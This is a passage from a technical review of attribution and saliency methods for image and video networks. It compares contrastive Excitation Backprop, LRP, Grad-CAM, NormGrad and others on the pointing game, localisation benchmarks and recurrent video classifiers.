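Contrastive maps beat every other method by at least 10 percentage points on both difficult subsets. They were also the best in 69 of COCO's 80 classes, with the clearest lead on small objects such as ties and remote controls. Without contrast, Excitation Backprop performed about as well as the plain gradient of 2013, scoring one point lower on the difficult part of VOC and about one point higher on COCO.

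The results on the other two networks were less favourable. On CNN-S, plain MWP scored 73.7% on VOC, below the gradient's 78.6%, and adding contrast raised it only to 78.7%, about level with the gradient. On VGG-16, MWP with contrast beat the gradient by 4 points on the full VOC set and by 10 on the difficult subset.

LRP's scores are surprisingly low, and on VOC with CNN-S it did worse than pointing at the centre. With the z+ rule, LRP would have given the same maps as MWP at the same layer, so the difference must come from using another rule, propagating down to the pixels, or both. Zhang and colleagues left LRP out for VGG-16 because the available software took about 30 seconds per map, and COCO alone would have needed more than 950 hours.

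Some misses may come from maps that faithfully show what the network used. The highest point could land on the tap when the named object was a sink, or on the ski poles when it was skis. Zhang and colleagues list these as failures and attribute them to the objects usually occurring together. The network may therefore have used the tap as evidence for a sink.

### Where the gain from contrast comes from

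Further tests on the difficult part of VOC, again with GoogleNet, show that contrast depends on the normalisation in Excitation Backprop, the division that makes each neuron's outgoing probabilities sum to 1. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and passed the contrastive signal down, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, one point below the centre baseline.

The small network shows why. Without the division, each input receives the product of its activation, its positive weight and the signal from above. For stripes, legs and trunk, the "elephant" map becomes (0, 12, 12) and the "not elephant" map becomes (6, 6, 0). The legs contribute half of each map, but the first map totals 24 and the second totals 12. Subtracting the second from the first gives (−6, 6, 12), so the shared evidence from the legs no longer cancels.

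Scaling each finished map to sum to 1 before the subtraction would fix this in the small network. In GoogleNet, it raised accuracy only to 58.1%, below the 60.4% of Excitation Backprop without contrast. Strongly active neurons gain influence at every layer of the backward pass, as they do in R-LRP, and scaling the finished map cannot undo this.

Contrastive subtraction raised the deconvnet's accuracy from 49.4% to 67.7% when its two maps were first scaled to the same total. This put it 7 points above Excitation Backprop without contrast, after starting 11 points below. The subtraction therefore contributes more to c-MWP's success than the probabilistic backward pass does on its own, though combining the two still worked best.

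The choice of layer mattered less for c-MWP than for the gradient. Accuracy was similar for maps with 56 and 14 cells along the shorter side, and c-MWP was only slightly less accurate at GoogleNet's last convolutional layer, where the shorter side has 7 cells. The gradient and the deconvnet gave no meaningful map at that layer. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither method uses the layer's activations. In a network that ends in average pooling, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same at every position, so all the information about location is in the activations.

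### The reversal on bounding boxes

The ranking changes when the task is to draw a box around the main object of an ImageNet picture. Zhang and colleagues kept the pixels whose value exceeded α times the map's average, drew the tightest box around them, and chose α for each method on held-out pictures. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. On about 50,000 pictures, plain MWP had an error rate of 38.7%, compared with 41.6% for both the gradient and the deconvnet, 48.1% for CAM, 57.0% for c-MWP and 57.8% for LRP.

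Suppose contrast reduces the map for "elephant" to the head, and the box around the head covers 40% of the box around the whole animal. The map's highest point is a hit in the pointing game, but the box is an error because its IoU is only 0.4. Lowering the threshold α can enlarge the box by adding weaker pixels, and the best α for c-MWP was zero, the lowest value available. Most of the boxes were still wrong, because the subtraction and truncation had already removed the rest of the object from the map.

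A similar trade-off appeared in a test with phrases instead of classes. Flickr30k Entities is a collection of photographs with five descriptive sentences each, in which annotators have linked every noun phrase to boxes in the picture. Zhang and colleagues used their network with about 18,000 tags to make a map for each word, averaged the maps of a phrase, and ranked 500 candidate regions by

f(R) = S_R / A_R^γ

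where S_R is the sum of the map's values inside region R, A_R is the region's area, and γ sets how strongly a large area counts against the region.

The top-ranked region matched the phrase in 28.5% of cases with MWP and 26.2% with c-MWP. For boxes that covered less than a quarter of the picture, c-MWP matched 21.2% and MWP 15.0%. The network was trained without location labels, but its results were close to those of a method trained on this collection. With the same candidate boxes, the correct region was among the first five for 49.9% of phrases with c-MWP and 50.3% with the trained method. The network did better than the trained method on animals, vehicles and musical instruments, the three rarest kinds of phrase in the training data, and clearly worse on small boxes.

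### Re-measurement with TorchRay

The 2016 comparison did not test contrastive maps against class activation maps on VGG-16, because the network's fully connected layers rule out CAM. Grad-CAM made that comparison possible. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) ran it in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, using TorchRay, a software library in which they reimplemented the common methods and the pointing game.

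They also added a perturbation method of their own. Earlier methods searched for a mask by trading off a high class score against a small and smooth mask, and the result depended on how much weight each aim received. Fong and colleagues instead fix the area a in advance and look for the smooth mask m of that area which keeps the score highest when everything outside it is blurred:

m_a = argmax Φ(m ⊗ x), where m covers a fraction a of the image x

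Here Φ is the class score and ⊗ is the selective blurring. Repeating the search for several mask areas finds the smallest region that scores as high as the whole picture, which they call an extremal perturbation. Each search takes 1,600 steps. The masks are nearly binary and have no single highest point, so for the pointing game they added the masks for four areas and blurred the sum.

| Map | VGG-16, VOC | VGG-16, COCO | ResNet-50, VOC | ResNet-50, COCO |
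|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| Gradient | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 / 53.0 | 39.1 / 31.4 | 77.2 / 59.4 | 42.1 / 35.3 |
| MWP | 77.1 / 56.6 | 39.8 / 32.8 | 84.4 / 70.8 | 49.6 / 43.9 |
| c-MWP | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 58.5 / 53.6 |
| RISE | 86.9 / 75.1 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 | 54.7 / 50.0 |
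| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 / 76.1 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 56.5 / 51.5 |

The c-MWP figures for VGG-16 reproduce those from 2016 to within half a point, but they do not reproduce the method's lead over others. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM beats c-MWP by about 7 points on both versions of the VOC test and by almost 5 on COCO. On ResNet-50, the two are level on VOC and c-MWP is about one point ahead on COCO. RISE and extremal perturbations, which need many passes through the network for every map, also beat c-MWP on VGG-16 but not on ResNet-50.

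Plain MWP scores 84.4% on ResNet-50, against 72.3% for the gradient. Part of this gap is due to the choice of layer, since MWP comes from a deep layer and the gradient in this table comes from the pixels.

### Choosing the layer, and NormGrad

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) tested each method at its best layer. The gradient then rose to 83.9% on VOC with ResNet-50 and 70.3% on the difficult subset, against 84.5% and 71.5% for plain Excitation Backprop, so the tie of 2016 held on a newer network. None of the nine methods in the paper's table did best at the earliest convolutional layer, though guided backpropagation did best at the input itself on VGG-16.

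A simpler method nearly matched the contrastive maps. It multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position of a layer and sums the products over the feature maps, which amounts to gradient times input inside the network. At the last block of ResNet-50, it scored 90.2% and 81.9%, against 90.7% and 82.2% for contrastive Excitation Backprop. In a network with average pooling, this sum equals the class activation map up to a constant factor, so it subtracts evidence against the class from evidence for it without a modified backward pass.

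Grad-CAM matched these scores only at the last convolutional layer. At most other layers of ResNet-50, it did worse than pointing at the centre of the image. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that early feature maps respond to dogs and cats alike, so only the gradient could distinguish them at a given position, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions.

Their own method, NormGrad, starts from training. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient for those weights is a sum with one term per position. The size of a term shows how much that position would contribute to a change in the weights during a training step. For a filter one cell wide, the term at position u is the outer product of the gradient vector g_u and the activation vector x_u, and its size is

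‖g_u‖ ‖x_u‖

To apply the formula at any layer, they imagine an extra convolution there that leaves its input unchanged.

NormGrad uses the size of each term and ignores its sign, so it does not distinguish support for a class from opposition to it. On the strip of three cells with a zebra on the left and an elephant on the right, the activation vectors are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the gradient for "elephant" is (−1, 3) everywhere. NormGrad gives about (9.5, 4.5, 6.3), with its maximum on the zebra. A selective version sets the negative products of gradient and activation to zero before taking the norm, which gives (0, 3, 6). On ResNet-50, the plain version scored 84.6% and the selective version 87.4%, both lower than gradient times activation.

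Rebuffi and colleagues also multiplied the maps from several layers, raising each map to a power that reflected its layer's weight. One way they set the weights was by measuring how well a simple classifier could recognise the class from each layer's features. With the best weighting, gradient times activation reached 91.2%, and 83.8% on the difficult subset, the highest figures in their ResNet-50 comparison. Contrastive Excitation Backprop fell to 88.6% when its maps were combined this way. Taking the best of several layers or weightings slightly inflates every method's score, so differences of about one point deserve little weight.

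The same paper gives a reason to be careful even with large differences. It compared VGG-16's maps for the most and least probable classes on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For plain Excitation Backprop and guided backpropagation, the two maps had a correlation close to 1 at every layer. The correlation was closest to zero for contrastive Excitation Backprop. It was negative for gradient times activation and Grad-CAM, since evidence for one class counts against the other. Taking one small training step before computing the map moved the correlation towards zero for nearly all methods, but required another forward and backward pass.

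Plain Excitation Backprop scored 77.5% in the pointing game with VGG-16, even though its maps hardly depend on the class. Most of that score must come from finding whatever object is prominent. The edge map that did so well in the 2026 tests on AI-generated images is a more extreme case, since it uses no information about the network.

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reused TorchRay's version of the pointing game and added a variant with resized images because VOC images differ in size. Most methods still worked on the enlarged images, but RISE could not be included because TorchRay's implementation of it accepts only one image size.

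### Location labels used for tuning

Choosing a layer, threshold or blur width by its localisation score requires images with marked objects. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) examined how much such tuning had contributed to progress in weakly supervised localisation, the task of finding objects with a network trained only on class labels. The field began with CAM, and later methods mostly tried to make the map cover the whole object, for example by hiding parts of the training images.

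Choe and colleagues first show that class labels alone may not determine where an object is. Many pictures of ducks show water but not the duck's feet, so water can be stronger evidence for "duck" than feet are. In that case, even a perfect estimate of the probability of "duck" given each patch ranks the water above the feet, and any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. An accurate map of this evidence therefore cannot outline the duck, and a method that does outline it must use information beyond the class labels.

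They argue that it came from tuning. Researchers had picked settings by looking at results or by scoring them on the test images. A shared threshold for drawing boxes also favoured methods simply for producing flatter maps, since more pixels pass the threshold and the box grows. In Zhang and colleagues' box test, the best α ranged from 0 for c-MWP to 5 for the gradient, so using a single value for all methods would have changed the ranking.

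To make the comparison fair, Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same annotated images, about 5 or 10 per class. They tried 30 random settings for every combination of method, network and dataset, and used the best threshold for each. On bird images, published scores had risen from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3%. In the new comparison, CAM averaged 63.8% across three datasets and three networks, and the best of five later methods was only 0.2 points higher. Always marking the centre gave 52.3%. A simple network trained directly on the annotated tuning images reached 75.7%, which suggests that those images are better used for training than for tuning.

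The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), added four of the gradient methods. It measured average precision over pixels, which combines the share of marked pixels that lie on the object with the share of the object that is marked, across all thresholds. On OpenImages, the average over three networks was 60.5 for CAM, 57.5 for Integrated Gradients, 54.8 for the gradient and 54.2 for guided backpropagation, compared with 46.7 for the centre baseline. SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's score on all three networks and fell below the centre baseline on ResNet-50, although people had judged its maps more coherent. All these maps were heavily blurred before scoring, because wider blurs had improved localisation on the tuning images.

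Tuning of this kind is harmless when the aim is to find objects and annotated pictures are available. It is harder to defend when the aim is to explain a network, because it selects settings that put the map on the object and may therefore hide the network's reliance on the water.

### Questions about artificial scenes

A more direct test uses images in which the location of the evidence is known in advance. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated pictures of 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that draws the scene records which pixels belong to the sphere, and the surface contains no information about the answer. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting,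 comparison or spatial relations.

The main measure is relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total relevance that falls on the right object. It resembles the measure μ that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used on photographs, but it uses exact outlines instead of boxes. Arras and colleagues also counted how many of the K highest-ranked pixels fall on the object, where K is the object's size in pixels. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the averages below cover only those correct answers.

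| Method | All simple questions | Object larger than 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The deconvnet and Grad-CAM did far worse than the rest. Grad-CAM had been among the best in the pointing game, so its high score on photographs did not carry over to this network and task. In this network, fully connected layers process pairs of positions after the last convolution, and the gradient can differ from place to place. Grad-CAM averages the gradient across positions, which then discards the information that singles out one object. Some Grad-CAM maps were blank, and Arras and colleagues left those out of the average score.

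In these rows, LRP and Excitation Backprop both use the z+ rule in every hidden layer and differ only in the final step to the pixels, where LRP uses the box rule. These results seem to contradict the evidence against the z+ rule from Binder and colleagues' deletion test and Kohlbrenner and colleagues' results on photographs. Mixing in the ε rule near the output, which had helped on photographs, gave equal or slightly worse results here.

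The likely reason is that the question enters the network before the final layers. A question about the cyan sphere and a question about a red cube produce different activations for the same picture, so even a rule that depends heavily on activations gives different maps. In an ordinary classifier, the activations below the output are the same whichever class is being explained. Arras and colleagues add that very similar maps for different classes may be correct for such a classifier, since it detects every feature in the picture before the last layer sorts them into classes. If they are right, the pointing game requires more class sensitivity than some networks have.

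The test assumes that the network uses only the object in question, but the network might identify the sphere's size by comparing it with its neighbours. The paper checks this assumption with questions about colour, which can be answered from the object alone. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02 on these questions, so the assumption seems reasonable for the simple questions.

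The tuning is a greater concern. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings, and one of ten ways to merge the colour channels, by which scored best on the benchmark itself. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 with the settings its inventors recommend. The merging that worked best for this measure squares the values, which favours maps with strong peaks. For instance, if one pixel on the object has a value of 2 and one off it has a value of 1, the object's share is two thirds before squaring and four fifths after. Samek also co-invented LRP, the top-scoring method, although its lead of 0.14 over Integrated Gradients is too large to come from small adjustments.

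### Grids and removable parts

Other tests change the picture or the network to control what can count as evidence. *Greedy PIG* (2023) describes the grid pointing game, which stitches pictures of different classes into one image. If the four pictures show a lawnmower, a taxi, an Egyptian cat and a bird called a jacamar, the map for "lawnmower" should have its highest values in the lawnmower's quarter. Always marking the most prominent object gives no advantage when all four are similarly prominent, and pointing at the centre of the image is useless.

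However, the network still receives the whole grid. If there is grass behind the jacamar and the network associates grass with lawnmowers, some of the evidence for "lawnmower" really is in the jacamar's quarter. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) avoids this problem with a setting called DiFull, in which each picture goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification layers. The score for "lawnmower" then cannot depend on the other three pictures, so any relevance assigned to them is an error in the map.

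Gradients and LRP avoid this error automatically, because their signals travel only along connections and none lead to the other pictures. Grad-CAM can make the error because it averages gradients over cells. Suppose a feature map has activations of 2 and 1 in two cells, and the score is 3 times the first cell alone. The gradient is (3, 0), which averages to 1.5, and multiplying the activations by this average gives a Grad-CAM map of (3, 1.5). The second cell receives half as much as the first, although it does not affect the score. DiFull can therefore show that a map is wrong, but a method can pass by following the network's connections even if it marks the wrong part of the lawnmower.

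In a third setting, DiPart, the pictures share the convolutional layers but have separate classification layers. Receptive fields near a border then overlap the neighbouring picture, as they would in an ordinary network. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) found results very close to those from DiFull. Small differences appeared for Layer-CAM and the backpropagation methods, mainly in maps at the input layer, where the overlap lets a little of the signal cross the border. This suggests that DiFull's results are not due solely to its artificial separation.

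*FunnyBirds* (2023) was built to test whether a map finds the right part of an object, which none of these grids do. It contains 50,500 generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the dataset records which pixels belong to each part. Because every complete bird has all five parts, removing one can never turn it into another species. An experimenter can therefore remove the beak, measure how far the network's score falls, and compare the drop with the relevance that a map gives to the beak. In the pointing game, a peak on the beak is a hit for any bird, but here it counts in the map's favour only if the network needed the beak to identify the species.

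## Recurrent video networks, 2017 to 2018

Explaining a video network's label requires finding when the evidence appeared as well as where. Computing a separate image map for each frame, the simplest approach, is inadequate for a network that feeds its frames to an LSTM. Excitation Backprop (EB) distributes a total of 1 within each image, so a frame without a dive gets as much total signal for "cliff diving" as the frame with the dive. Each map also explains only the image network's response to that frame, while the label depends partly on information the LSTM retained from earlier frames.

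### Re-running a captioning network

Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, used a perturbation method to find the frames behind each word of a caption. In their network, a convolutional network turns 26 evenly spaced frames into 26 vectors. An LSTM reads these in order and then generates a sentence one word at a time. To test frame i, they remove all the other vectors, run the LSTM again and record q_i(w), the probability of the word w given that frame alone. The loss for the frame is

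Loss(i, w) = log(1 / q_i(w))

A smaller loss means the frame supports the word better on its own. Each frame's vector is an average over positions, so the same procedure works for regions if the activations at a single position replace that vector.

Ramanishka and colleagues then reverse the sign of the losses and rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which can make a trivial difference look important. If "phone" has a probability of 0.5 given one frame and 0.01 given another, its losses are 0.7 and 4.6. For "a", which the network can predict from grammar, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.89, with losses of 0.11 and 0.12. After rescaling, both words score 1 for the first frame and 0 for the second. Ramanishka and colleagues acknowledge that the concentrated maps of words such as "a" and "is" come from this step.

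In one of their examples, the network captioned a video of a skier "a woman is skating on the snow". The most important regions for "skating" were on the snow, with little weight on the skier, which they suggest could explain the mistake. A test that compared this map with a box around the skier would have counted it as a failure.

With 64 positions in each of 26 frames, a full set of maps takes 64 × 26 + 26 = 1,690 runs of the LSTM, although the runs are independent and can share one batch. A more basic limitation is that the method evaluates each frame separately. Opening and closing a door can look identical in any single frame, and maps built from single frames cannot show that the evidence was the order of the frames.

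### Excitation Backprop through time

Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, replaced the repeated runs with a backward pass. They call the plain version EB-R and the contrastive version cEB-R. Their action classifier follows the design of Donahue and colleagues, with VGG-16 as the image network and a single LSTM layer. Unrolling the LSTM turns it into a chain of identical copies, one per frame, each connected to its frame's features and to the copy before it. cEB-R then takes five steps:

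1. Place a 1 on the chosen action at the last time step and a 0 on every other action.
2. Send this signal back along the chain with the EB rule. At each copy, some of it goes down to that frame's features and the rest goes to the previous copy.
3. Divide the values that reach the features by their total over all neurons and all frames.
4. Repeat the first three steps with the weights of the classification layer negated, and subtract the second result from the first.
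5. Carry the difference down through each frame's convolutional network, using that frame's activations, and stop at the last block of convolutions.

EB-R leaves out the fourth step.

A chain of single neurons illustrates the second step. Suppose the memory at each frame is h_t = ReLU(x_t + ½h_{t−1}) and the three frames supply 4, 2 and 1. The memory is then 4, 4 and 3. The last frame supplied 1 of the final 3, so it gets a third of the signal, and the other two thirds go back to the second copy. There the frame and the older memory each supplied 2, so the remaining signal splits equally. Each of the three frames ends up with a third. The first frame supplied four times as much as the last, but its evidence was halved twice on the way to the output.

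The EB rule requires non-negative activations, but an LSTM's tanh functions can output negative values, so Bargal and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU. They cite earlier comparisons of recurrent networks in which the choice of activation function made little difference, and they report similar performance on their own tasks.

This substitution weakens their claim that the method needs no retraining. An LSTM trained with tanh would compute something different after the change, so it would probably need retraining. The maps would then explain the modified network rather than the original, as with CAM.

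### Sharing a signal at a gate

The EB rule divides a signal among the terms of a sum, but an LSTM also multiplies. Its forget gate scales the old memory, and another gate scales the new content. There is no obvious way to divide a signal between the factors of a product, since doubling either one doubles the result. Bargal and colleagues do not state in the paper how they divide the signal between a gate and the value it scales, so anyone reproducing the method has to look for the rule in their released code.

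Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, had already proposed an LRP rule that gives all the relevance to the value being scaled and none to the gate. They argue that the gate already has its effect in the forward pass, where it determines how much of the value reaches the layers above and so how much relevance comes back. For example, if the old memory is 2, the forget gate is ½ and the new content adds 3, the memory becomes 1 + 3 = 4, and the old memory gets a quarter of the relevance. With the gate fully open, the old memory would supply 2 out of 5 and get 40%.

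Their tests used sentences from film reviews instead of video. In the maps for "very negative", words such as "not" had negative relevance before "horrible" and positive relevance before "good", so a word's relevance depended on its context. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gives the gates no relevance.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives. One splits relevance equally between the gate and the value it scales, one splits it in proportion to the two numbers, and one splits it in proportion to their absolute values. Like LRP's basic rule, the proportional split can produce very large relevances when the two numbers nearly cancel. If the gate is 0.9 and the value is −0.8, their sum is 0.1, so the gate receives 9 times the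 incoming relevance and the value receives −8 times.

They tested the rules on LSTMs trained to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence, where the right answer is known. Each number should receive relevance in line with its value, and every other position should receive none. Giving all the relevance to the scaled value achieved this almost perfectly, as did gradient times input and two other methods, but the three alternative splits did not.

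The successful rule would transfer easily to EB-R because a gate's value lies between 0 and 1, so the backward pass could treat it as a fixed excitatory weight. However, the rule gives a frame no credit for changing the label through a gate, as when a change of scene closes the forget gate and erases the evidence for an earlier action.

In a 2018 interview with RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily*, Zunino said that extending the method to the LSTM was the hardest part, and that they solved it by normalising the probabilities over time. EB already divides the signal at every neuron, so if the pass through the LSTM preserved the total, the values reaching the frames would sum to 1 without further division. Needing this step suggests that the pass lost or gained signal, perhaps at the gates. Dividing every frame by the same number restores the total but doesn't change the proportions between frames, so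 it could not correct a gate rule that favoured the wrong frames.

The formula changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier preprint, Bargal and colleagues divided each neuron's values by that neuron's total over the frames, which would give every neuron equal weight regardless of how much signal it received. In the final version, they divided by the total over neurons and frames together. The temporal and captioning results are identical in both versions, so they probably corrected the description without changing the experiments.

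### From frame sums to a segment

To find when an action happens, Bargal and colleagues add up the values in each frame's map. They start from the frame with the highest sum and extend the segment in both directions until they reach a frame with a negative sum. For example, if five successive frames have sums of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, they start from frame 3 and get a segment that runs from frame 2 to frame 4.

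Over a whole clip, the sums total about zero, because cEB-R subtracts one map from another and each map totals 1. These five sums total 0.7, so they must come from a longer clip whose remaining frames total about −0.7.

So even when the action fills the whole clip, some frames must have negative sums, unless every sum is zero, and the segment will leave them out. When the action is absent, the procedure will normally still return a segment, just as contrast usually produces a map for an absent class. The sums therefore rank the frames of a clip against each other but cannot show that the action took place.

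### Pointing at people in UCF101

Bargal and colleagues first tested how well the maps showed where in the frame an action took place, using 3,207 videos from 24 classes of UCF101 with a box around the person performing the action in each frame. A map scored a hit if a circle 15 pixels across, centred on its highest point, touched the box. For comparison, they ran each method on a network that treats frames as separate images.

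| Method | Separate frames | Through the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| EB | 55.8% | 61.5% |
| Contrastive EB | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Gradient | 37.3% | 39.2% |

All three methods scored higher when the signal passed through the LSTM, and EB improved most, by 5.7 points. An earlier test on 14 of the classes gave EB a similar gain, from 60.5% to 67.1%. The way the signal is divided over time cannot explain the gains, because scaling a frame's whole map does not move its highest point. The LSTM may direct the signal to better features within each frame. But the comparison involves two networks, so if training with the LSTM changed VGG-16's weights, that change may explain some of the gain.

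The 61.5% score is also hard to judge because the comparison has no centre baseline. In the photographs that Ramanishka and colleagues used, always pointing at the centre hit the right box for 64.7% of phrases that referred to people. UCF101 has different pictures and boxes, so this figure does not carry over directly, but it is high enough that EB-R might do no better on UCF101 than always pointing at the centre.

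The contrastive version, cEB-R, scored more than 22 points lower than EB-R, although contrast had raised scores on photographs. Bargal and colleagues attribute the drop to the boxes containing the people performing the actions. Many of the actions involve a person standing up, so the person does little to distinguish them, and contrast removes evidence that the classes share. In their examples, EB-R marked the surfer and the basketball player, while cEB-R marked the waves and the hoop.

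This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, cEB-R's maps could be faithful despite their low score. But the plain gradient scored almost the same, and its maps may have missed people because they were noisy. Either cause could produce a low score in the pointing game. Covering the waves and measuring the drop in the "surfing" score would have tested the explanation directly, but Bargal and colleagues report no such experiment.

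### Finding actions in time

For a controlled test of localization in time, they joined UCF101 videos of different actions. Some clips had 16 frames, with one action in each half. In these, the cEB-R values summed over each frame were on average positive during the chosen action and negative during the other, changing sign at the join. They also made 128-frame clips by inserting the chosen action at a random position in another video.

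The next table gives their mean average precision, a score that rises with the share of actions found and falls with false alarms. A segment counts as correct if its overlap (IoU) with the true segment is at least 0.5. The probability baseline marks each frame +1 if the network gives the action a probability of at least 0.5 there, and −1 otherwise.

| Length of action | Told the length? | Probability | EB-R | cEB-R |
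|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 frames | yes | 8.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| 41 frames | yes | 28.2% | 38.5% | 53.2% |
| 65 frames | yes | 47.7% | 56.3% | 73.5% |
| 11 frames | no | 3.4% | – | 4.1% |
| 41 frames | no | 9.5% | – | 47.9% |
| 65 frames | no | 35.7% | – | 62.0% |

EB-R has no result for unknown lengths because its sums are never negative, so the segment would never stop growing.

Contrast helps here, as it did on photographs. Long actions are easy to hit by chance, so the scores for known lengths need a baseline. If every position in the clip is equally likely, a randomly placed window of the right length overlaps the action enough to count in about 6% of clips for 11-frame actions, 28% for 41 frames and 56% for 65. Average precision also depends on how the guesses are ranked, and random guessing would score below these figures. cEB-R scores above them at all three lengths, so it does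 locate the actions, but it nearly always fails on 11-frame actions when it must also find their length.

The baseline is weak because the threshold discards most of the information in the probabilities. A probability that rises from 0.05 to 0.45 when the action begins counts as −1 throughout. The task is also easier than most real ones, since the whole scene changes at each join.

THUMOS14, a collection of untrimmed videos, is more realistic. Bargal and colleagues cut 213 annotated test videos into 128-frame clips and played the pointing game in time, where a hit means that the frame with the highest sum falls within the annotated action. Random pointing scored 57.3%, cEB-R scored 65.1%, and pointing at the frame where the network gave the action its highest probability scored 65.8%. cEB-R therefore lost the clear lead over probability it had in the joined videos once the baseline could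 use the probabilities without a threshold. Unlike the probability, cEB-R also maps where in each frame the evidence was.

They also report 77.4% for cEB-R and peak probability together, and conclude that the two are complementary. They do not explain how they combined them. If a hit by either one counted, the method had two chances, and two independent random guesses would reach

1 − (1 − 0.573)² ≈ 82%

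This estimate assumes that every action is equally easy to hit. Actions vary in how much of a clip they fill, which lowers the expected hit rate for two random guesses, so 77.4% may or may not be better than that. If the two signals were instead merged into a single point, a gain of almost 12 points would be strong evidence that each contains information the other lacks.

In the detection test on THUMOS14, cEB-R scored 57.9%, close to the 60.3% and 61.1% of the best two methods compared, which had been trained on the start and end points of actions. But Bargal and colleagues gave cEB-R the true label, so it only had to find the segment, while a detector normally has to recognise the action too. The required overlap was also just 0.1, so a one-second segment inside a ten-second action would count as correct. The result shows that a network trained only on labels retains useful information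 about time, but it does not show that cEB-R matches trained detectors.

### Tracing the words of a caption

cEB-R can also start from a word. Bargal and colleagues used a captioning network that averages the features of all frames and passes the average to a two-layer LSTM. The backward pass starts at the time step where the network produced the word, runs back through the earlier words to the average, and then divides the signal among the frames according to their activations. For the caption "A man is talking about a phone", the map for "phone" marked the phone only in frames that showed one.

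Averaging gives the same result whatever the frame order, so this network cannot use the order of events. Its maps over time can show which frames contained the features behind a word, but "opening" and "closing" are as hard to separate as they were with Ramanishka and colleagues' single-frame method.

No video dataset at the time linked the words of a caption to both locations and times in the video, so the only quantitative comparison used photographs from Flickr30k Entities. Both groups gave their models the human-written captions and ran the pointing game on each noun phrase.

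| Method | Hits |
|---|---|
| Random point | 26.8% |
| Centre of the picture | 49.2% |
| Ramanishka and colleagues | 50.1% |
| cEB-R | 51.2% |

cEB-R's lead over the centre is only two points. Its lead of about one point over the earlier method compares two captioning networks as well as two ways of making maps, since Bargal and colleagues used VGG-16 where Ramanishka and colleagues had used the newer Inception-V3.

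Results differed between categories. Ramanishka and colleagues' method beat the centre baseline by 9 points on animals but lost to it by almost 5 on people, perhaps because photographers centre people more often. Bargal and colleagues add that supplying a human caption may lower their own method's score. If the network would not have chosen a noun itself, the forward pass may barely activate the evidence for it, leaving little for the backward pass to trace.

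## Convolutional video networks and the separation of appearance from motion, 2017 to 2026

Bargal and colleagues could find the frames behind an action label, but a marked frame does not show whether the network recognised the movement or only the surroundings. *Interpretable human action recognition in compressed domain* (Srinivasan, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2017), an early use of LRP on video, largely avoided this problem because it explained a classifier that works from motion vectors. A compressed video file stores these vectors to record how far each block of pixels has shifted from another frame, so the method needs to decode only part of the file.

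Srinivasan and colleagues classified videos with a support vector machine, a standard classifier before deep networks, rather than a neural network. They summarised each video as a Fisher vector, which describes how a set of local measurements departs from a typical distribution. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) had already extended LRP to Fisher vectors for photographs. Srinivasan and colleagues applied it to HMDB51, a collection of videos of human actions, and traced the relevance back through every step to the input. In many cases, a few frames contributed most of the evidence for the predicted class.

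### Relevance at the edges of a clip

A 3D-convolutional network takes whole frames, so its maps can mix appearance and movement. Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, applied Deep Taylor Decomposition to C3D, with the z+ rule in the hidden layers and the box rule at the pixels. The network had learned 487 sports from about a million YouTube videos, in clips of 16 frames. To see how it used time, they added up the relevance in each frame and divided by the total for the clip:

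P_t = Σ_p R_{p,t} / Σ_{p,t} R_{p,t}

Here p indexes the pixels and t the frames. Dividing the relevance equally among the 16 frames would give each 6.25%. Anders and colleagues averaged the shares over 1,000 test videos and fitted a parabola, q(t) = Bt² + Ct + D. A positive B means that the ends of the clip receive more relevance than the middle, and the fitted B was 0.0010. The curve gives each end frame roughly 9% of the relevance and the middle frames about 4% each.

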